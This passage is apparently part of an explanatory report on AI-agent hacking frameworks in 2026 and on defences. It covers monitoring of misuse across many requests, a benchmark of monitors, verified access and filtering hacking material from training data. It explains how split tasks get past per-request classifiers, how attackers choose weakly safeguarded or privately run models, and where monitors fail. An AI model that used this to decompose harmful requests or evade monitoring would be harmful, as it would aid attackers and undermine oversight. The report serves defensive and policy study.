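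Other observers described the state of automation differently. Three days before Google's report, Cisco Talos wrote that it had seen frameworks automate the entire attack chain. On December 5, The Hacker News wrote that people had still chosen the targets and overseen the runs in the campaigns documented so far. These statements are compatible if "fully automated" refers to the technical steps after a person sets the goal. None of these reports describes an attack in which software also decided whom to attack and why, which would be a larger change.

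### Switzerland's five cases

In late November, the director of Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre said that four of the country's first five confirmed attacks by AI agents had succeeded. Three of the five targeted critical infrastructure operators, and two of those succeeded without causing major disruption, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026).

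The Swiss figure of four out of five and Vapor Panda's nine out of more than 200 measure different things. The Swiss victims came forward voluntarily, and an organisation is much more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt, so the Swiss figure can't be read as a success rate for AI agents. The agency has not identified the attackers. It named ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI as examples of such tools, but did not say that the attackers in the five cases had used them.

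| Campaign | Attempts or targets | Reported break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-0940, with ARTEX | More than 2,250 cloud tenants | "Many organizations", no number |
| Vapor Panda, with ARTEX | More than 200 organisations | Malicious software planted at nine |
| CyberStrikeAI activity | At least 19 organisations | No number |
| Swiss cases, frameworks not named | Five confirmed attacks | Four |

The agency also said that the number of freely reachable AI attack tools had nearly doubled since October. Like the count of ARTEX consoles, this figure measures availability and doesn't show that attacks doubled.

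### What the government agencies concluded

The FBI's November notice focused on ARTEX. In *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on December 5, the bureau extended its warning to similar frameworks and said attackers had used AI against critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that the FBI uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because of an executive order from the Trump administration.

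The FBI did not name any victims or groups or announce any arrests. CISA gave slightly more detail in its November 30 alert, reporting that it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving these frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that a spokesperson declined to tell reporters how many federal agencies were involved. CISA also did not separate attempts from break-ins, so no success rate can be calculated from its alert.

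Several federal departments reported security incidents that autumn, but CISA did not say which incidents involved these frameworks. American companies and agencies also had a series of technology outages, most of which officials attributed to technical faults.

CISA's main conclusion was that the frameworks increase the speed and scale of attacks, so attackers can reach more organisations and try more ways in, but don't change the attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they target. Britain's NCSC reached a similar view in a November statement, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. It had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Some caused downtime, while others gave attackers a foothold for further work by agents. The attackers exploited old problems, such as exposed credentials and missing authentication, but worked faster, more persistently and at low cost.

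*AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that Swiss, Italian and German agencies also described familiar attacks that moved faster. The agencies' agreement lends this finding some support, but their accounts are not fully independent. CISA refers readers to the FBI and NCSC statements and to research by Google and Microsoft, and much of the FBI's November notice draws on published research. The strongest support comes from agencies that observed incidents themselves, including CISA, the NCSC and Italy's response team.

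The conclusion is about techniques, and the danger to an organisation may still have changed. An old weakness in a neglected supplier portal may have been safe in practice because no attacker had time to look there. The FBI found that ARTEX is particularly good at finding and exploiting such systems, which get less attention than an organisation's main applications. If agents make searching easy, organisations can no longer rely on being too unimportant to attack.

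### What defenders can still do

The frameworks generate a lot of traffic, which gives defenders a chance to notice them, but it is difficult to act on the alert before the agents finish. The FBI's December notice recommends automating the first steps, such as cancelling stolen credentials and isolating affected computers, and having people review them afterwards. CISA similarly advises organisations to authorise and test such steps before an attack.

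Italy's response team also noted that each of the agents' actions looks like normal use of a system, and that only the actions' origin, frequency, order and volume reveal the attack. Defenders therefore face much the same problem as a model that receives one harmless-looking part of a split task, but unlike the model, they can examine all the activity on their own network together.

Ordinary precautions also remain useful if attackers' techniques have not changed. CISA recommends exposing fewer systems to the internet, patching known flaws promptly, limiting what each account can do, and using login methods that resist phishing. The FBI reports that security software blocked some attempts by ARTEX users to move further inside a network. None of these measures depends on which model the attacker uses or whether that model refuses harmful requests.

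### Whether the frameworks help beginners

The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once. This is plausible because the framework handles the planning and connects the tools, but the best-documented campaigns provide little evidence of it. Storm-0940 has been active since 2021, and Cisco Talos found that ARTEX's malicious users were largely profit-seeking criminals and groups linked to China. Some of the criminals may be beginners, but the published accounts rarely describe the attackers' abilities.

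In a separate study of how attackers use AI, Cisco Talos found that their existing skill greatly affected what they achieved. Novices could create malicious tools, but with limited abilities and success, while advanced users produced much more sophisticated ones. Guru and colleagues, by contrast, found that skill was only weakly related to the rest of their risk score. Both results may be right, because that score did not predict whether an attack would succeed.

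A good test would give beginners and experts the same framework and defended network, and include a group without AI. Without such a test, the best-supported claim is that frameworks let capable attackers handle more targets. They probably also enable some attacks by people who couldn't have carried them out before, but no one has measured how many.

### Which models the frameworks use

ARTEX has no model of its own. According to the FBI, it can connect to Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi. Chinese models were the most common on the attacker-controlled copies that researchers analysed, and the inexpensive DeepSeek Flash models dominated. The FBI attributes their popularity to a balance of ability and low cost, and to a lack of visible safeguards when a request is framed as penetration testing.

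Chinese models refuse many plainly harmful requests, as GLM-5.3 did in DecompBench. But penetration testing is legitimate work, and a model alone can't verify who is requesting it.

The FBI doesn't give each model's share, and the sample covers only copies that researchers could examine. Attackers who protected their servers better may have preferred other models. TrendAI could not establish which models the operator used for the CyberStrikeAI activity in Japan.

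People can run an open-weight model privately or use it through a company's online service, where the company may see their requests and close their accounts. The FBI doesn't say how many attackers ran DeepSeek privately. The findings about DeepSeek therefore show that attackers chose models with weak safeguards, but not necessarily that no one could monitor them.

One of Google's cases provides better evidence of deliberate evasion. Google suspects that UNC6508, a group linked to China, broke into organisations' cloud systems and used their computing power to run an open-weight model. The developers of commercial models could not see this activity. At a security conference in August, researchers from Accenture and Google Cloud said attackers were turning to open-weight models to get around the safeguards on leading commercial ones, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

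Attackers can also get access to commercial models through other people. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes middlemen who provide anonymous access to premium models. In November, according to CyberScoop, the NCSC said attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access. The hacktivist in Anthropic's September report got similar access with stolen keys.

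### How much refusals matter

With resold or stolen access, the attacker's requests still go to the AI company's model. The model can refuse them, and classifiers can block them. Bans and identity checks are less effective because the company sees the reseller or the original account holder instead of the attacker. If it closes the account, the attacker can buy access through another account.

If an attacker runs an open-weight model privately, a refusal delays the attacker but rarely protects the victim, because the attacker can try again, remove much of the safety training or choose another model. The developer can limit the model's abilities before release, for example by removing hacking material from the training data, but has little control afterwards.

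Refusals may not be a strong obstacle, even on models with safeguards. Cisco Talos found that most of the attackers it studied persuaded models to comply without sophisticated methods. This probably understates the effect of refusals, because people who gave up after one would leave less evidence for researchers to study.

Refusals can still push attackers towards weaker models. The 2024 team of specialist agents failed completely on open-weight models. But a weaker model may be good enough when attackers mainly exploit old vulnerabilities, as they did in the autumn of 2026. Refusals by the most capable models probably do more to prevent attacks that require unusual skill, such as finding new flaws in well-protected software.

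The frameworks also make task splitting less important as a way around refusals. ARTEX's lead agent receives the target and the objective, so a cautious model in that role could refuse at the start. An attacker who picks a compliant model doesn't need to hide the goal from it. In that case, dividing the work among agents mainly helps the attacker work faster and reach more targets.

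## How AI companies detect misuse spread over many requests

An attacker who uses an AI company's online service gives the company a copy of every request, including those that look harmless. A filter that checks each request separately doesn't use the earlier ones. Cross-request monitoring, which research papers call stateful defence, analyses many requests together, so it can detect a plan that no single request reveals. However, it also raises false alarms, and it works only where the company can see the requests.

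### Why one request is too little evidence

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) describes a case in which people applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models to draft cover letters and answer interview questions. Many honest applicants do the same, so a request for a cover letter alone gives a filter no reason to block it. Signs of fraud appear when the requests are compared. For example, an account that requests letters for a dozen applicants with different names but the same work history would look suspicious.

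A more accurate filter for single requests would not solve this problem, because the information needed to recognise the misuse is in the other requests. The classifiers that labelled nearly all of DecompBench's parts harmless were therefore not malfunctioning.

A cross-request monitor stores some of what each user sends and checks it again when a new request arrives. If the requests seem to add up to a harmful plan, the company can block the latest one, close the account or pass the case to an investigator. The monitor only has to detect the plan before the user finishes it, so it can miss the first part, or even most of the parts. Longer plans also give it more evidence.

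### A benchmark for monitors

To test such monitors, Brown and colleagues needed questions that were harmful enough for well-guarded models to refuse and too difficult for weak models without safeguards to answer. An attacker who can get the answer from a weak model on their own computer has no reason to use a monitored service. Existing tests did not meet both conditions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet refused fewer than 0.1% of the questions in one widely used set about dangerous knowledge.

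The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing questions to make them more dangerous, which produced about 4,800 questions. They kept the 4,042 on which several capable models agreed about the answer, then the 1,227 of those that Claude refused, and finally those that two weak models usually got wrong. This left 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly and 50.6% when the researchers split them into parts.

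They then measured how well monitors could distinguish parts of the refused questions from parts of similar questions that models answer freely. Their measure, the AUC, is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. For comparison, they tested the per-request classifiers on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules.

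| Monitor | AUC, split requests | AUC, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier, one request at a time | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| The same classifier, trained on examples of the attacks | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Trained classifier, judging a user's requests together | 0.79 | – |
| Larger general model, judging a user's requests together | 0.86 | – |

Judging requests together helped the small trained classifier very little. The larger model's score rose from 0.71 on single requests to 0.86 on grouped ones, probably because it was better at working out what the requests had in common.

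Detection also depended on which old requests a monitor kept. The simplest version reread a user's most recent requests, fewer than 100 in all. It worked well when about half of an attacker's requests were harmful, but failed when harmless requests filled its memory. The version in the table instead keeps the most suspicious requests from a user's whole history, up to 30 out of as many as 400, so later harmless requests can't displace them. It needs only a small store of text and one additional model call. But when most of an attacker's requests were harmless, false alarms still rose significantly with every classifier the researchers tried.

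The researchers simulated these users by assembling each one from a pool of requests. Even the harmless requests came from questions about sensitive subjects, so the two groups were probably harder to tell apart than most real users. Other conditions made detection easier than it would be for a company. The classifier was trained on a fifth of the examples, and one model wrote all the attacks, whereas a company has to detect attackers it has never seen. The monitor could also trace every request to the right user. Sun, Zhao and colleagues found in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) that monitoring becomes much weaker when a service cannot tell which requests come from the same person.

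### False alarms among a million users

Even a very accurate monitor flags mostly innocent people if attackers are rare. Suppose a hypothetical service has a million users, 100 of whom are attackers. Its monitor catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. It would flag 90 attackers and about 5,000 innocent users, so investigators would have to review about 57 people for each attacker they found. At half an hour per person, the reviews would take one investigator more than a year of full-time work.

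The general formula uses *b* for the share of users who are attackers, *c* for the share of attackers the monitor catches, and *f* for the share of innocent users it wrongly flags:

people flagged per attacker found = 1 + *f*(1 − *b*) ÷ (*c* × *b*)

With the same invented service, some improvements help far more than others.

| Monitor | Attackers found | Innocent users flagged | People flagged per attacker found |
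|---|---|---|---|
| As described above | 90 | About 5,000 | 57 |
| Catches every attacker | 100 | About 5,000 | 51 |
| Wrongly flags 0.05% instead of 0.5% | 90 | About 500 | 6.6 |
| Covers only 10,000 users, including all the attackers | 90 | About 50 | 1.6 |

Focusing on a small group of users that contains the attackers greatly reduces the burden of false alarms, while catching the last ten attackers barely changes it. A company might focus on users who ask for help with security work, but honest testers and attackers send similar requests, so the monitor would wrongly flag more than 0.5% of the honest testers.

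The hypothetical monitor is also much better than the best one in the benchmark. If the scores of attackers and innocent users follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor needs an AUC of about 0.997 to catch 90% of attackers while wrongly flagging 0.5% of innocent users. With an AUC of 0.86, a monitor that wrongly flags 0.5% of innocent users would catch only about 15% of attackers, and would flag about 340 innocent users for each attacker it caught. This conversion is rough, and most real users are easier to clear than the simulated ones, but it suggests that an AUC of 0.86 is far too low for automatic bans on a large service.

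A flag can still justify a closer look. Suppose a second check keeps 90% of flagged attackers and only 2% of flagged innocent users. That would leave 81 attackers and about 100 innocent users, few enough for investigators to examine individually. The second check has to use different evidence, such as payment details or the origin of the traffic, because another program that reads the same requests would tend to repeat the first one's mistakes. Anthropic found the 2025 espionage campaign in two such stages, an automated alert and then a human investigation.

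### How companies look for patterns, and the privacy objection

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an approach that combines two kinds of monitoring. Classifiers check users' requests, and check Claude's answers before or after users receive them. Investigators use Clio and hierarchical summarisation to find patterns of misuse across large numbers of conversations. In hierarchical summarisation, a model summarises each conversation and then summarises the summaries, so that an investigator can see whether hundreds of routine exchanges about programming serve a single purpose.

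After the 2025 campaign, Anthropic expanded its detection and kept developing methods for finding large attacks spread over many accounts. By June 2026, according to Guru and colleagues, the company was developing signals for agent behaviour, such as long series of actions without human involvement or a model deciding by itself where to go next in a network. It was also extending its use of probes, small programs that look for signs of misuse in a model's internal activity instead of its text. These signals could help with split tasks because they depend on how an attack proceeds, which is harder to disguise than the wording of one request. Anthropic gives no catch rates or false alarm rates for any of these methods, so it is unknown where they fall between the benchmark's best monitor and the invented one.

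Privacy is the main objection to judging requests together. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and employers' secrets, and a company can't compare a user's requests over several months without keeping them in some form. A company can reply that software does nearly all of the reading, that summaries can leave out personal details, and that a monitor like the one in the benchmark keeps at most 30 requests per user. This is a good answer for most users, but it is less reassuring for people the monitor wrongly flags, since somebody may then read the conversations that looked most suspicious when taken out of context. Each false alarm can therefore intrude on a user's privacy as well as take up investigators' time.

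### Blocking requests and closing accounts

Anthropic's classifiers block prohibited requests as they arrive, so the attacker never receives an answer. Blocking works best on obviously harmful requests, so it can supplement monitoring across requests but not replace it. The main objection is that blocking also obstructs defenders, which the companies address by offering them verified access.

Closing an account, unlike blocking a single request, interrupts everything the account was being used for, including activity that no classifier recognised. A banned attacker can return with another account, and the hackers in the 2025 campaign had many from the start. But a ban still makes more work for the attacker, who has to find a new account and rebuild whatever the old one contained.

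### Verified access for defenders

OpenAI divided its access programme for security work into two tiers in August 2026. Poireault (2026), in *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, reports that the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, removes some of the company's restrictions, and Daybreak Red gives access to models built for security work. A month later, OpenAI offered defenders $1 billion in AI credits, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*. Verified access is of little use to a hospital or a small town that can't afford to use the model, and the credits address this problem.

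Verification also makes monitoring easier. If an AI company knows that a user works for a bank and tests the bank's own systems, a request aimed at a foreign ministry stands out. The same request from an anonymous user is harder to judge because the company doesn't know what work the user does. Once honest testers move into a verified group, attackers probably make up a larger share of the remaining users who ask for exploits, so a flag on one of those users is stronger evidence of misuse.

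Stolen accounts are a serious weakness of this approach. An attacker who takes over a verified professional's account gets the professional's permissions and good reputation. The hacktivist whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029 ran a campaign for a month on stolen access keys. A sudden change should be easier to notice in a verified account, which has a known owner and a normal pattern of work, and the company can call the owner to check. This works only if the company looks for such changes and attackers don't imitate the owner's habits. A sensible compromise is to require phishing-resistant login for any account with wider permissions and to keep the strictest blocks in place even for verified users.

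Identity checks also exclude some legitimate defenders. An independent researcher, or a volunteer who maintains free software, may find it harder to prove who they are and what they are authorised to test than an employee of a large security firm would. State-backed attackers may be able to set up a convincing company, so verification is better at keeping out casual criminals than at keeping out spies.

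### Sharing information between companies

Each AI company can see only the activity on its own models, but companies can partly make up for this by sharing threat intelligence. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic regularly gives partners in government and industry technical indicators and descriptions of attackers' methods. A company that receives a list of internet addresses used in a campaign can search its own records for them and find accounts whose requests looked harmless. In effect, the companies are monitoring requests across services, though with much less information than each has about its own users.

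Sharing information between AI companies raises the privacy objection again, since users have not agreed to let one company tell its competitors about them. Companies can limit the harm by sharing technical traces instead of conversations, but attackers can change traces such as addresses within hours. A description of how a group of attackers works stays useful for longer, though it produces more false alarms when other people work in similar ways.

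### Removing hacking material from training data

Developers can't monitor or ban an attacker who runs an open-weight model privately, or filter their requests, so some have tried to limit what the model can do. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing security-related material from its training. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot kept general programming in the training data and wanted to avoid extending the "absolute frontier of cyber capability" with a model anyone could download.

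Moonshot measured the effect by training one version without the removal. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, and Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that a model had three attempts to produce a working exploit for each. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these scores:

| Model | Share of exploit tasks solved |
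|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it erased only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Maier calls the effect modest, which is fair. Moonshot found that much of the skill came from security content in general training data and from security tasks used in later training. Exploiting flaws also requires ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot had good reasons to keep.

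The timing of the removal may also have limited its effect. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the removal could not undo what Kimi K3 had already learned in its first and longest stage of training.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered the data for that first stage and then tried to teach the models the missing biological knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied afterwards. The researchers note that a few thousand more steps would cost an attacker very little. They expect the cost of good training material to be the larger obstacle, since an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help. That would deter many criminals but not a state, and material on hacking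 is probably easier to find than material on biological weapons.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) describes a newer method that goes further than filtering by actively suppressing a subject during the first stage of training. The test used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Restoring a small model's medical knowledge to the level of an unfiltered model's took more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. Nobody has yet shown that this works for hacking skill in a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has roughly 3,000 times as many parameters as the one tested.

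Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes AISI's warning that the growing hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Moonshot replies that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get attention, and that its model is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

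Later evidence is consistent with that claim but not very reassuring. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones. The released Kimi model matched Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Data removal had not prevented the open model from carrying out long attacks, and the closed models were several months ahead.

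Removal by one developer also does little to protect potential victims if another developer's model is better at the same task. DeepSeek's Flash models, which the FBI found were the most common choice on attackers' copies of ARTEX, already outscored the released Kimi model on Moonshot's test. But without the removal, Kimi would have scored 4.8 points higher than DeepSeek's model and given attackers a better model than they could already download. Removal makes the most sense as a way to limit how fast open models improve at hacking, and it would have to be common practice among their developers to work.

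### Whether the rules call for tests of combined models

Jones and colleagues recommended that companies test a new model together with models attackers can already get. Neither the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI nor California's SB 53 explicitly requires this, though the European code comes closer.

The code, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Developers that sign it agree to assess the risk of cyber attacks. The code lists access to other AI models and interactions with other AI systems among the things that can make a model dangerous. Developers' tests must draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could. Since attackers can combine models, a developer could reasonably conclude that its tests should too. However,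 the code doesn't specify such a test or which other models to include.

SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but lets them choose the tests. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so most phishing falls below the threshold. For cyber attacks, the law covers models that act without meaningful human oversight. A campaign in which people approve each stage, as they did in 2025, might therefore not qualify, however much damage it did.

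The California law mentions combinations only in an exception, which excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. The capable model clearly did contribute in Jones and colleagues' experiments, so the exception would not necessarily protect its developer. But a developer that never tests its model in combination with other software may not find out how much the model contributes.

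### Protection that works whoever wrote the attack

CISA's advice to defenders includes phishing-resistant login methods, which work no matter who or what wrote the email. A passkey or hardware security key replaces the password with a secret that stays on the user's device. The device uses the secret only for the web address where the user registered it. A fake login page has a different address, so it receives nothing an attacker can use, however convincing the email was.

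If an employee in the Braunschweig trial had had no password, they could not have given one away after clicking a phishing link. Fraudsters can still persuade someone to transfer money or to approve a sign-in that the fraudster started. The Russian-linked group GTG-20006 abused the normal sign-in process of cloud email services, and affiliates of ShinyHunters stole login tokens, which prove that a user has already signed in. Organisations therefore also need to restrict which sign-ins they accept and to cancel stolen tokens quickly.

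Fast patching has a similar effect on exploits, because a tool that exploits a known flaw fails on a system where that flaw has been repaired, no matter how many agents run it. Guru and colleagues call for repairing flaws sooner after they are found and for tolerating less insecure code. They expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, by finding flaws before new software ships, but they expect the transition to be difficult.

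After finding a flaw, an organisation still has to test the patch, because a bad one can stop an important system. Some old devices no longer receive patches at all. Attackers don't have to be this careful, so AI that speeds up both sides may at first help attackers more. Organisations can reduce this advantage by deciding in advance which systems they will patch without waiting for full tests, and by disconnecting from the internet any systems they cannot patch.

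In August 2026, more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which asks for a global surge in defensive work. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments after OpenAI's newest models solved the hardened Zero Energy network. Assessments that assumed only a few skilled teams could get through good defences may already be out of date.

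Patching can't stop an exploit for a flaw that only the attacker knows about, such as those GTG-10007 collected, so an organisation also has to limit what an intruder can reach after getting in. It can do this by giving each account only the permissions it needs, separating important systems from the rest of the network, and watching for unusual movement between them.
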